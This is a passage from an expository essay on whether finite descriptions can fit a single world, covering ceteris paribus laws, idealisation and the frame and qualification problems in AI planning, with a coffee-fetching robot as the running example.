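The description of the cube ended with "and nothing else". Without those words, it would also fit a world with a second cube far away. A list of what exists stays true if something else exists too. "The robot is in the lift with a cup of coffee" is true whether or not there is a moth in the lift, and a billion more facts of this kind could still leave out the moth. If every world could have been part of a larger one, no such list fits just one world.

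The obvious reply is to add a totality clause, "and that is all", to the description. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1918 that a list of particular men never amounts to a statement about all men unless one adds that these are all the men there are. In 2001, David Chalmers and Frank Jackson argued that ordinary truths, for instance about water, follow from a basic set of truths about microphysics, conscious experience and the thinker's own location, together with a "that's all" statement. This statement means that the world contains no more than the basic truths require. Without it, nobody could derive negative truths, such as that there are no ghosts.

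A totality clause rules out anything beyond what a description covers, but it does not supply missing details. "There is a ball with some mass, and that is all" rules out a second ball but leaves the first ball's mass open. The clause makes a description complete only if the rest of it is already specific about everything it covers. Chalmers and Jackson start from the whole microphysical truth, which no actual agent could write down.

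An agent also needs some reason to believe the clause. It can look to check that nobody else is in the lift, but it cannot check that nothing else exists anywhere, since something far enough away would make no difference to what it observes. People who are only imagining a world can stipulate that it contains one cube. The robot cannot do this, because it has to describe what would happen if it rode the lift. If it described a world containing only a robot, a cup of coffee and a lift, there would be no building for the lift to be in. That description might come closer to fitting one world, but none of the robot's actions could lead to that world. Planning software often uses a much narrower clause, which treats unlisted facts of certain kinds as false for a given task.

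### Describing a world from inside it

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no calculating machine could predict all of its own future states, even if classical physics governed everything. This is partly because a machine changes its state by recording it, so a complete record is out of date by the time the machine finishes it.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a version based on size. An agent that modelled its world in every detail would have to model itself the same way, and that self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. They also describe a problem that extra memory would not solve. If the builders of an unfinished road will look at a map of its final route and then build the road differently, no map they see can be accurate.

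*The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they are deterministic. For example, suppose a robot's memory can be in 1,024 states, and a light switch outside the robot can be on or off. Together they have 2,048 possible states, and the robot cannot distinguish two states in which its memory is the same and only the switch differs. An observer that cannot distinguish all the states may still be able to identify some of them, so this result, like the counting argument, leaves room for a description that fits exactly one.

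*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that, whatever the laws of physics are, any inference device in the universe has at least one quantity it cannot infer. Let *u* be a complete history of the universe. The device has a setup, *X*(*u*), and gives a yes-or-no conclusion, *Y*(*u*). Both depend on *u* because the device is part of the universe. To infer a quantity, the device must be able to answer every question of the form "Does the quantity have this value?", using a setup for each question that guarantees the right answer in every history with that setup. Now consider the quantity that is "yes" when the device concludes "no", and "no" when it concludes "yes". If the question is whether this quantity is "yes", either conclusion is wrong, so the device cannot infer the quantity.

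Unlimited computing power would not help the device, and neither would answering after the event or having the correct answer loaded beforehand. But Wolpert also showed that for any single quantity there is a possible device that infers it. The theorem therefore does not identify any fact that is beyond description, and an onlooker could write down the opposite of whatever the device concluded.

The size argument has a weakness, because something can contain a full description of itself without containing endlessly nested copies. This instruction is an example: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it will print the whole instruction, because the quoted words are half of the text and are printed twice. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that programs in general can obtain and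 use their own complete text in a similar way. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) applies the technique to a set of square tiles that simulates itself, so that large blocks of tiles behave like individual tiles. Each block contains a simulated computer that looks in its own workspace for the information it needs about its program.

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, used Kleene's theorem to show that a universe could simulate itself. Divide a universe into a computer and everything else. Assume that a program could calculate how the universe changes, and that the computer can run any program, with its data coming from outside. Then for any length of time Δ*t* there is a program *n\** that satisfies the equation

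*T*<sup>*n\**</sup>(*w*₀) = *g*(Δ*t*, *w*₀, *n\**).

The left side is the output of program *n\** when its input is *w*₀, the starting state of everything outside the computer. The right side is the state of the whole universe after Δ*t*, if the computer starts with *n\** loaded. The program therefore calculates the state of the universe that contains it, including the computer running it. However, it finishes only after the moment it describes, so the agent could not use this perfect account for planning. Wolpert does not assume that our universe meets the conditions.

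This result is consistent with the earlier theorem because the simulation describes the computer at an earlier moment, while the question a device cannot answer correctly is about the answer it is giving. Together, the two results show that being part of a world limits when and how reliably an agent can answer questions about it, but does not prevent a part of the world from describing all of it.

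Demski and Garrabrant similarly concede that an agent much smaller than its universe might know the true laws and the starting conditions, and so have a description that fits only its own universe, yet be unable to work out most of the consequences. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines ideal agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. The hypotheses these agents consider include the true universe, with themselves in it. The construction relies on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. When any definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. The construction shows that being part of the world does not in itself prevent an agent from having a true hypothesis about all of it. But according to Demski and Garrabrant,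 agents built on such oracles need unlimited processing power, so no actual machine could be one.

### Referring to a world and describing it

"The actual world" is short and picks out exactly one world, but it doesn't describe that world. Like "here" or "today", it gets its reference from the circumstances in which someone uses it, so people in a different world could use the same words to refer to theirs. By contrast, someone could check whether a description fits a detailed account of a world without knowing which world they were in. Hamkins and colleagues draw a similar line in mathematics, where defining π as "the value of the constant symbol π" would be a kind of cheating.

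Planning seems to involve a more useful phrase, "the world that would result if I did this". If the agent performs the action, the phrase refers to the actual world, but again without describing it. If the agent rejects the action, it is harder to say which world the phrase refers to. Suppose the robot considers tossing a coin to choose between the stairs and the lift, but doesn't toss it. If the toss would have been purely random, it is unclear whether the coin would have landed heads.

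Stalnaker's 1968 theory of conditionals selects a single world for each supposition: the one most like the actual world among those where the supposition is true. Lewis objected that several worlds can be equally similar. If we suppose that an untossed coin had been tossed, a world where it lands heads seems to be as close to the actual world as one where it lands tails. On Lewis's account, "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are then both false, because each fails in some of the closest worlds. "The world that would have resulted" then has no referent, because more than one world fits the description.

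Stalnaker later replied that in such cases it is indeterminate which world the theory selects. Every way of settling the matter gives either heads or tails, so the natural claim that "either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is true, although neither half is. But nothing determines which of the candidate worlds the phrase refers to. The same happens when an action is loosely specified, since "taking the stairs" covers many different climbs. Someone could insist that there is a fact about how the untossed coin would have landed. The phrase would then refer to one world, but the robot could not find out which, so it could not use the difference between the candidates to choose.

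A more complete description of the agent can even make it harder to consider alternative actions. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a program that can take $5 or $10 and receives the amount it takes. Before choosing, it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one where *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10.

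Now let *S* be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If *S* had a proof, the program would find it, given enough time, and take the $5. The first half of *S* would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the program would not take the $10, and in its logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The program can prove all this, so it can prove that if *S* is provable, *S* is true. Martin Löb's theorem then lets it prove *S* itself, so it takes the $5.

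Treating "if I took the 10" as an ordinary logical "if" is a mistake, because a description that settles what the agent will do is inconsistent with any other action. The agent therefore cannot evaluate the other option just by adding it to the description. It has to give up part of what it knows about itself, and Demski and Garrabrant count how to do this among the major open problems.

### A program that generates a universe

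Suppose exact laws determine everything that happens in some universe, and it began in a very simple state. A short program could then contain the laws and the starting state and calculate every later state. With the clause "and nothing else exists" added, the program would be a finite description of an enormous and varied world. Unlike the description "the actual world", it would also have content that someone could check.

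*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that no finite algorithm could reproduce our universe. It assumes that a complete theory of physics includes truths that no formal procedure can verify, and concludes that any program would leave them out. In reply, *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) points out that undecidable statements limit what anyone can know or prove, but not necessarily what a process can generate. A program would fail to reproduce the universe only if getting from one physical state to the next required solving an undecidable problem, and there is no evidence that it does.

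A finite description can settle questions that no general method can answer. The Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. The rules and the starting pattern fix the whole history, and anyone can run it step by step. But no general method can determine, for every starting pattern and every cell, whether that cell will ever switch on.

The starting state is a more serious difficulty. The program in Wolpert's equation needs *w*₀ as an input, and the laws alone fit as many universes as there are possible starting states. If the starting state contains infinitely many independent details with no pattern, no finite program can include them. Random events cause a similar problem. Wolpert suggests handling them by giving the program an endless string of random bits, but any description that fixed a single history would have to include those bits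 too. Nobody knows whether our universe has a short enough complete description, and an agent that had one would still need grounds for believing it.

A finite description may therefore fit exactly one world. Plausible examples are the world of the solitary cube and a universe with exact laws and a simple beginning. To fit only one world, a description's vocabulary must cover every respect in which worlds can differ, its general statements must settle whatever it does not list, and it must exclude anything further. But no known planning agent can justify such a description of the futures it is choosing between. Each description it plans with fits many worlds, and although better sensors or a larger memory would let it exclude some of them, more than one would remain.

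## Ceteris paribus clauses and idealised descriptions

A description that fits many worlds can support a prediction that comes true in some of them and fails in others. When the coffee robot calls the lift, the lift comes in some worlds, but in others the power fails a second later. Planners usually deal with this by adding to the prediction the unspoken condition "if nothing interferes", or "other things being equal". The Latin for the second phrase is *ceteris paribus*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces its use in economics to 1295.

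In *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem*, Russell illustrated the need for such a condition with a ticket machine. Someone puts a penny in the slot, but an earthquake upsets the machine before the ticket comes out. However short the delay between a cause and its effect, something may happen in between. To guarantee the ticket, the cause would have to include the surroundings as well as the penny. But a rule of the form "same cause, same effect" is useful only if the same cause can occur again, and the more of the surroundings the cause includes, the less likely it is to recur. Russell put the probability of repetition at "almost nil" when the whole environment is included. Even if the surroundings had just thirty independent features, each as likely to be present as absent, a later occasion would match all thirty only about once in a billion times.

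Events recur only under descriptions that omit most details, such as the temperature of the penny. Because of these omissions, rules based on such descriptions can have exceptions. Still, most of the surroundings make no difference to the result. Russell allowed that there might be no exception to the rule that a stone above a certain mass and speed breaks a pane of glass below a certain thickness. A planner might therefore hope to list the few features that matter and ignore the rest.

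Canfield and Lehrer (1961), in *A Note on Prediction and Deduction*, argued that the list of conditions a law requires cannot be finished. Their example is the law that a thread breaks when it carries more weight than it can hold. If a magnet holds up the weight, the thread survives. Adding "and there is no magnet" to the law deals with this case, but a hand under the weight would have the same effect. The law also needs the condition that there are no other disturbing factors, and they argued that every attempt to define this condition away requires a further one. They concluded that if scientists had to deduce predictions from laws and initial conditions, prediction would be impossible.

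The regress depends partly on vocabulary. The single condition "the total force stretching the thread exceeds its strength" covers magnets, hands and everything else. But then an observer who sees a heavy weight on the thread must also know that no other force is acting to predict that it will break. Artificial intelligence researchers call the similar difficulty of listing everything an action requires the qualification problem.

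### What "other things being equal" can mean

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguished two conditions that the phrase "ceteris paribus" covers. A *comparative* clause applies to statements about how a change in one variable, X, affects another, Y, and requires every other variable that X does not influence to stay constant. Variables that X does influence must be free to change, since otherwise X could not affect Y through them. An *exclusive* clause requires disturbing factors to be absent.

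Exclusive clauses can be definite or indefinite. A *definite* clause specifies all the factors it excludes, so an exceptionless statement can replace the hedged one. An *indefinite* clause excludes whatever might interfere, without a list. The three kinds of clause give three readings of "if the robot calls the lift, the lift comes":

| Clause | What the statement then means |
|---|---|
| Comparative | If two occasions differ only in whether the robot calls the lift, and in what the call affects, the lift comes on the occasion with the call and not on the other. |
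| Definite exclusive | The lift comes after every call made while the power is on, the doors are shut and the shaft is clear. |
| Indefinite exclusive | The lift comes after every call unless something interferes. |

Holding other factors constant does not ensure that interfering factors are absent. If the power is off on both of the occasions in the first row, other things are equal, but the lift does not arrive either time. The comparative statement is therefore false unless an exclusive clause restricts it to occasions when the power is on. Many familiar generalisations need both kinds of clause. For example, "An increase in demand raises prices" requires supply to stay constant and price controls to be absent.

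The readings also support different inferences. From a comparative statement, the robot can infer whether calling the lift is better than not calling it, which is often enough to make a choice. (People also attach comparative clauses to preferences, as when someone prefers hot coffee to cold, other things being equal.) The robot could test the statement by tossing a coin to decide whether to call and comparing the results, without knowing anything about motors or cables. However, the test supports the statement only for conditions like those during the trials. To infer that the lift will come, the robot needs an exclusive statement and some reason to think its condition holds.

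### False or empty

Indefinite clauses lead to a dilemma. Without a clause, "if the robot calls the lift, the lift comes" is false, because lifts sometimes fail. A definite clause excludes some failures, but the lift can usually fail in ways the clause doesn't list. An indefinite clause excludes every failure, but if "interference" means whatever stops the lift from coming, the statement means only that the lift comes unless it doesn't. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts 1999) quotes Marc Lange's 1993 version of the dilemma, on which many supposed laws either state a relation that does not hold or state no relation at all. A planner can use neither kind of statement, because a false rule can mislead it and an empty rule fits every outcome.

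A ceteris paribus clause has content only if people can identify an interference without first checking whether the prediction came true. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, Lange (2002) imagines a runner, Jones, who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile, ceteris paribus. Jones explains that the clause excludes muddy tracks, injured legs and similar conditions. Jones then fails on a dry track, in good health, and blames the date, the third Sunday in March. The date is nothing like mud or an injury, so the clause no longer has a definite meaning as Jones uses it. Anyone who understands lifts, however, would count a blown fuse as an interference, because it is enough like a power cut. On this view, a clause can be open-ended and still have a meaning, because the known examples guide people in new cases.

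### Completing the statement

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, held that the missing conditions usually exist, even if the science to which the generalisation belongs has no words for them. For example, there may be no psychological explanation of why someone failed to act on a desire, although a neurologist could explain it. Fodor's basic idea was that each physical form a cause can take has a "completer", a further condition that guarantees the effect when combined with that form of the cause, although neither guarantees it alone. For the lift, the completer would be a long physical condition about voltages, wiring and cables.

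Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compared a ceteris paribus clause to a cheque. Someone who uses the clause promises that, whenever the prediction fails, there is an explanation supported by independent evidence. This excludes invented excuses, but it still admits far too many supposed laws. Earman and Roberts consider the claim that, ceteris paribus, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and there is independent evidence of that structure. Schurz showed that these accounts even make it a law that, ceteris paribus, a person who looks to the right will see a kangaroo.

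These accounts would help a robot more after a failure than before one. If the lift does not come, the robot can infer that something prevented it and look for the cause. But it cannot infer in advance that the lift will come. The claim "if the robot hums, the lift comes" would also seem to pass their test, because each failure can be explained by the fact that nobody pressed the button.

*Ceteris Paribus Hedges* (Strevens 2012) avoids the problem of the humming robot by linking each statement to a particular causal mechanism. On this account, "ceteris paribus, ravens are black" means that the birds' natural colouring mechanism makes them black when it has what it needs and nothing disrupts or reverses its effect. If a pollutant turned some ravens grey by blocking that mechanism, those ravens would not be counterexamples, even if biologists had never heard of the pollutant. But if the mechanism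 itself made ravens grey, the statement would be false. Similarly, the statement about the lift concerns the mechanism that connects the call button to the motor, which does not involve humming.

The statement therefore has content, but its users may not know all of it. Strevens calls such conditions "opaque", because scientists can rely on them without being able to list them or always tell whether they hold. The robot can infer that the lift will come if the mechanism works undisturbed, but this does not establish whether the mechanism will work undisturbed today.

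### Close enough for a purpose

Lange also argues that a law need not be exactly true even when none of the recognised interferences is present. It can still be a reliable rule of inference, meaning that its conclusions are close enough to the truth for some purpose. People who use such a rule need to know only the interferences that are common enough and large enough to matter. Boyle's law, for example, states that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume is constant at a fixed temperature. Its discoverers did not know that the size of molecules, the forces between them and their sticking to the container cause deviations. They could still rely on the law at fairly low pressures and high temperatures, where these effects were too small to matter for their purposes.

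A rule could also be reliable by coincidence, so Lange adds a requirement about what would have happened in other circumstances. A set of rules is "stable" for a science if the rules would remain reliable under every supposition that is relevant to the science and consistent with the rules. One example is the proposed law *S* = *cA*<sup>*z*</sup>, which relates the number of species on an island, *S*, to its area, *A*, where *c* and *z* are constants for a given group of species and islands. The law would probably have failed if the Earth had lacked a magnetic field, since cosmic rays might then have prevented life. Biologists who study islands do not ask about that case, but they do ask what would happen if an island were half as large. If *z* is 0.3, the island would have about a fifth fewer species, a prediction that someone planning a nature reserve could use. Lange leaves open whether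 the law is reliable enough.

Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, define invariance in terms of interventions. An intervention on a variable changes it from outside and affects other variables only through that change. A generalisation about how Y depends on X is invariant if it holds for at least two values of X, at least one of which an intervention would bring about. Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, adds that invariance comes in degrees, because some generalisations hold under more changes than others.

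This is very close to what a planner needs, since its own actions are usually interventions. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but forcing the needle down does not cause one, whereas pressing the lift button does bring the lift. A pattern with no exceptions in past data can therefore still be a poor guide to action.

Economic policy in the late 1960s and early 1970s may have run into this problem. As Strevens recounts, many economists were confident that higher inflation went with lower unemployment, which may explain why governments tolerated inflation to create jobs. Both inflation and unemployment then rose. The relation held only while people's expectations of inflation stayed constant, which was unlikely once governments were manipulating inflation.

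A planner that knows a relation is invariant can infer what its action would change, but only in the settings and background conditions where the relation holds. The test for invariance requires a relation to hold in only two settings, so a relation can pass and still fail in a third. Lange's standard also depends on the purpose. A lift that comes after 95 calls out of 100 is reliable enough for fetching coffee but perhaps not for fetching a defibrillator.

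### Tendencies and how they combine

John Stuart Mill denied in 1836 that laws have exceptions. A rising balloon does not violate the law that heavy bodies fall, because the real law is that they *tend* to fall, and here the air has the greater effect. Nancy Cartwright developed the idea into an account of experiments. An experimenter who removes all disturbances can see what a factor does alone, and can use the result to understand other situations where the factor keeps the same capacity. On this view, the lift keeps its disposition to come when called even during a power cut, so the statement needs no ceteris paribus clause.

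Earman and Roberts object that a tendency may or may not prevail, so citing one does not explain what actually happens. The philosopher Peter Lipton also argued that a disposition has definite content only if someone specifies the conditions in which it shows itself. Specifying them as "when nothing interferes" would bring back the original difficulty.

Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, answers both objections for fundamental physics. A disposition is fully manifested when the system is isolated, with no other factors present, whether or not they would interfere. No system is ever completely isolated, but physics also has laws of composition, which determine the joint result of several dispositions. For example, physicists calculate the energies of a carbon monoxide molecule by describing its rotation and vibration separately and then combining the descriptions. Neither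 the rotation nor the vibration occurs in the molecule exactly as it would in isolation, but both contribute to the molecule's energies.

Laws about isolated systems are also testable. Hüttemann compares Newton's first law, under which a body moves in a straight line at constant speed unless forces act on it, with an invented rival under which every body rotates unless forces act on it. Both laws describe only the behaviour of bodies free of forces, and no such body exists. But as experimenters reduce the force on a charged object, its motion comes closer to what Newton's law predicts and no closer to rotation.

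A planner with a law of composition can infer a great deal. If a robot pushes a 20-kilogram trolley with a force of 30 newtons against 10 newtons of friction, the net force is 20 newtons, so the trolley accelerates at one metre per second squared. But Hüttemann concedes that precise laws of this kind probably do not exist outside fundamental physics, although rougher local rules could do the same job. Isolation also makes little sense for a lift, because an isolated lift would have no power supply. If the robot knows only that the lift tends to come when called, it can't infer that the lift will come.

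### What normally happens

Schurz proposes that in the life sciences, "ceteris paribus, birds can fly" means that birds can normally fly, which implies that most of them can. Living things regulate themselves imperfectly, but those that spent most of their time in a faulty state would not have survived. Anyone can therefore test the statement by counting how many birds can fly. However, normal behaviour can be rare. In an example from Strevens, "sperm fertilise eggs" is true because sperm do so when the conditions are right, yet very few ever do.

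If "normally" implies "mostly", then "the lift normally works" means that the lift works with a probability above one half. The earlier calculation showed that trying the lift first saves time on average whenever this probability is above one quarter. The robot should therefore try the lift first, even though it doesn't know the exact probability.

Wolfgang Spohn explains normality through beliefs instead of frequencies. A thinker ranks possible worlds by how exceptional they are. The most normal worlds have rank 0, worlds with exceptions have rank 1, worlds with exceptions to those exceptions have rank 2, and so on. A hedged law holds in all rank 0 worlds. A robot with such a ranking expects the lift to come, but it can give up this expectation without contradiction when it sees an out-of-order sign.

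Martin Smith, in *Ceteris Paribus Conditionals and Comparative Normalcy*, uses a similar ordering to define hedged conditionals. "If A, then ceteris paribus B" is true if B holds in all the most normal worlds where A holds. There are many such worlds, because countless details don't affect how normal a world is. The clause therefore rules out some of the worlds that a finite description fits, but does not narrow them to one.

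A ceteris paribus clause may even exclude the actual world from the worlds being considered. In Smith's example, rain has kept some friends from going to the cricket. Unknown to them, a mechanical fault has also stopped all the trains, their only way of getting there. "If it had not rained, then other things being equal we would have gone" can still be true, because the trains are running in the most normal dry worlds. So "if A, then ceteris paribus B" and "A" can both be true while B is false. To predict B, a planner needs the further premise that the present case is normal in the relevant respects.

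### Laws without exceptions

Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, deny that fundamental physics needs ceteris paribus clauses. One supposed example of a law that needs such a clause is that a metal bar expands in proportion to its rise in temperature. The law fails if someone hammers on the end of the bar or encases it in a rigid material, and the list of exceptions seems endless. In the language of physics, though, all of them are ruled out by the single condition that no external stresses act on the boundary of the bar.

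They also distinguish a theory's laws from its applications. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation contain no clause about interference. Someone who uses them to predict planetary orbits from gravity alone has to assume that other forces are too small to matter at the desired accuracy. But this condition is precise, and the theory determines how small the neglected forces must be.

Earman and colleagues accept that hedged statements are useful in other sciences but deny that they state laws. "Ceteris paribus, all Fs are G" does not tell us whether a particular F is G, or even how probable that is, unless we add that nothing is interfering. If people can check this addition, they can replace the clause with it and have an exceptionless law; otherwise, the statement is untestable. On one proposal they consider, "ceteris paribus, smoking causes cancer" is shorthand for more exact evidence,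 such as the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers and the effects of tobacco compounds on cells in the laboratory.

The argument is persuasive against indefinite clauses, and a planner loses little by accepting it, because a record of 97 arrivals after 100 calls supports a decision whether or not anyone considers it a law. But even with exceptionless laws of physics, the robot would still have to assume that nothing interferes. To deduce the lift's arrival from those laws, it would have to describe all the forces on all the relevant parts and add a totality clause stating that there are no others. The assumption would then be in the description of the case instead of in the law, and the robot would be no better able to check it.

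### Abstraction and idealisation

Leaving a force out of a description is different from stating that the force does not exist. An *abstraction* leaves features out, as the coffee robot's model leaves out the temperature of the coffee, and it may be true of our world along with many others. An *idealisation* states something known to be false of the real system, such as that a floor has no friction or that a lift arrives the instant the robot calls it, so the many worlds it is true of do not include ours.

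Kepler's rule is that planets move in ellipses. Lipton (1999) points out in *All Else Being Equal* that no planet actually does, because the other planets influence its motion. According to Earman and colleagues, physicists derive the ellipse by assuming that the universe contains only two bodies. This assumption is a false totality clause, since it holds in many possible worlds but not in the actual one.

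The same model can be abstract in one part and idealised in another. The coffee robot's model states do not mention spills, which is an abstraction. But its rule for riding the lift excludes them, so the rule is false if coffee sometimes spills on the way, even though each model state could truly describe some moment. Omitting a feature from the states leads to false predictions when a rule is written as if that feature never made a difference and it sometimes does.

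### Acting on a false description

A choice can be correct even if the description behind it is false, provided the error is too small to change which option is best. The robot's model leaves out the wait for the lift, so it predicts four minutes by lift and seven by stairs. If the actual wait is shorter than three minutes, the lift is still quicker and the robot chooses correctly. More generally, if each prediction could be wrong by up to *e* minutes in either direction, the predicted order is certain to be right when the predicted times differ by more than 2*e*.

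An idealisation that is harmless for one task can make a plan for another task fail. Suppose a robot pushes a trolley towards a desk and releases it at one metre per second, and friction then slows the trolley by 0.1 metres per second each second. A model without friction predicts that the trolley will reach a desk three metres away in three seconds. It actually takes about 3.7 seconds, which may well be close enough. For a desk six metres away, the model predicts six seconds, but the trolley stops after five metres.

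A weaker, true statement therefore justifies acting on the model: over short distances, friction delays the trolley only slightly. This statement leaves the exact arrival time open, so it is an abstraction, and our world is one of those it describes. Lange's reliable rules work in this way, as does Mill's example of the tides, which Lange quotes. The attraction of the sun and moon accounts for most of a tide's height, while the wind and the shape of the sea floor alter it locally. A captain who relies on the general prediction can allow for these local effects by keeping some extra depth under the ship.

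Where disturbances shrink smoothly, an agent can also correct an idealisation step by step, adding first friction and then the slope of the floor. This works for planets and trolleys but less well for living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are no disturbances whose removal would turn a real bird into an ideal one that necessarily flies. Birds fly because of their complexity, so a description of a bird has to keep much of that complexity. A lift is similar, so a robot that needs to know whether a lift will come learns more from the lift's record and state of repair than from a simplified model of a lift in isolation.

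The frictionless model predicts that the trolley will arrive after both the three-metre push and the six-metre push. Friction makes one of these predictions false, but the model has no variable for friction, so the robot cannot tell from the model which one. The robot can find out how far to trust the model only by measuring how real trolleys slow down or by using a second model that includes friction.

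## How planning systems assume that nothing else changes or interferes

A planning program reaches only the conclusions that its sentences and rules support, so programmers have had to spell out what people can leave unstated when they add "other things being equal" to a prediction. They have written down two separate assumptions. The first is that an action changes only what its description mentions, and the second is that nothing stops the action from working.

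### Writing down what an action does

McCarthy and Hayes wrote their facts about actions in the situation calculus, a logical notation for world-states and what follows from them. Its *fluents* are functions that have a value in each world-state. The coffee robot's four variables become the fluents coffeeMade, holdsCoffee, atOffice and liftWorks. If only the robot acts, result(*a*, *s*) can stand for the world-state that follows when it performs action *a* in world-state *s*.

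An action axiom connects a precondition with an effect. For riding the lift, it is:

If atOffice(*s*) is false and liftWorks(*s*) is true, then atOffice(result(ride, *s*)) is true.

This holds for every *s* and does not describe any world-state in full.

McCarthy and Hayes admitted that the notation is only approximate. There may be nothing that determines exactly what would follow an action that nobody is going to perform, such as the sale that Mr Smith is not going to make. They concluded that in such cases result(*a*, *s*) is defined only in certain representations of the world, not in the world itself. They called this a blemish and hoped that someone would find a better device.

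### The frame problem

The robot cannot yet prove that its plan to use the lift will work. It starts in the kitchen and makes coffee, and the axiom for making coffee implies that there is now coffee. To pick up the coffee, the robot must still be in the kitchen, but no axiom implies that making coffee leaves the robot where it was. A world where the robot jumps to the office as soon as the coffee is ready satisfies every sentence so far, so the proof fails at the second step.

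McCarthy and Hayes considered a plan to look up someone's number and telephone them. They could not prove that the caller still had a telephone after opening the phone book, so they had to add that as an assumption. They named this general difficulty the frame problem, and sentences about what an action leaves unchanged became known as frame axioms. In lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the number of these axioms at about 2 × *A* × *F*, where *A* is the number of actions and *F* is the number of fluents. The factor of 2 allows for one axiom saying that an action leaves a true fluent true and another saying that it leaves a false fluent false. One of their examples is that electing a new prime minister of Canada does not change an object's colour.

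The coffee robot has five actions and four fluents, so the formula gives 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 statements. Five are false because each action changes one fluent, which leaves 35 statements about what stays the same, compared with five about what changes. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents would need about 200,000 statements about what stays the same.

STRIPS, a planning system that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, assumes that an action changes only what its listed effects mention. The coffee robot's original model follows the same convention, which avoids the need for frame axioms. Each action in STRIPS has a list of preconditions, an "add list" of facts that become true and a "delete list" of facts that stop being true. For handing over the coffee, the preconditions are that the robot is at the office and holds coffee, the add list is empty, and the delete list contains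 "the robot holds coffee". In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher Pollock calls this approach helpful but a "kludge", because a human works out the consequences of each action and builds them into the lists.

Planners of this kind usually also make the *closed-world assumption*, which treats every fact missing from the description of a state as false. The coffee robot's starting state then needs only one entry, "the lift works". That entry alone fits eight of the sixteen model states, but the closed-world assumption narrows them to one, in which there is no coffee and the robot is empty-handed in the kitchen. The assumption is a totality clause for a fixed vocabulary. It is reasonable for a railway timetable, since an unlisted train probably does not run, but riskier for a list of obstacles that a robot has noticed.

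The frame problem also has a solution in ordinary logic. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* describes an idea that Andrew Haas proposed in 1987, which is to state which actions could have produced a given change. If a robot was holding something and no longer is, for example, it must have put the thing down. In 1991 Raymond Reiter combined statements of this kind with the effects of actions in *successor-state axioms*, one for each fluent. The axiom for holding coffee applies to any action *a* that the robot can perform in *s*:

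holdsCoffee(result(*a*, *s*)) is true if and only if
*a* is picking up the coffee, or holdsCoffee(*s*) is true and *a* is not handing it over.

Under one axiom, a robot carrying coffee keeps the coffee unless it hands it over, so it still has the coffee after riding the lift. Four axioms like this replace the robot's 35 frame axioms and five effects.

The words "only if" add a totality clause about causes, since they imply that no other action affects whether the robot holds coffee. None of the robot's actions affects whether the lift works, so the lift's axiom is just that liftWorks(result(*a*, *s*)) is true if and only if liftWorks(*s*) is. A lift that works now will therefore work after any number of steps. The designer built in this result without meaning to, by leaving breakdowns out of a list of causes that is assumed to be complete. Pollock identifies the general assumption behind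 this, that nothing important happens except as a result of the agent's own actions.

Successor-state axioms describe change concisely, but reasoning with them can still be slow. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) distinguishes the problem of representing what stays the same from the problem of inferring it. A program that infers each of 1,000 facts separately at each of 100 steps makes 100,000 inferences, nearly all of them about facts that have not changed.

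### The qualification problem

Even if an action changes only what its description mentions, it may fail. The axiom for riding the lift has the precondition that the lift works, but the ride can still fail if someone is holding the doors open upstairs or the robot is too heavy. For their telephone plan, McCarthy and Hayes imagined that the page with the number might be torn out, that someone might have inked over the entry, or that the person being called might suddenly be incapacitated. A designer could add each case as a precondition, but there would always be more, a difficulty known as the qualification problem.

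McCarthy's *Circumscription* uses a puzzle to illustrate the assumption that nothing else interferes. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A solver suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If the setter excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When the setter gives the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add to the puzzle that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat. People understand this without being told, and he wanted a rule that would let a program do the same.

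In 1980, McCarthy proposed circumscription, the rule of assuming that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the facts. If the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, circumscribing "block" lets us conclude that there are no other blocks. If the only fact is that A or B is a block, we can conclude that exactly one thing is a block, either A or B. Circumscription keeps only the *minimal* models, where a model is an interpretation that makes all the facts true. A model is minimal if no other model gives the property to only some of the same things and agrees with it about everything else.

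McCarthy applied this to the boat by writing the rule that people can cross in a boat unless something prevents it, and then circumscribing the things that prevent it. If the facts do not imply that there is a leak or a missing oar, the program concludes that there is neither. If someone later mentions a leak, the program withdraws its conclusion. In ordinary logic, whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Logicians call reasoning without this property nonmonotonic.

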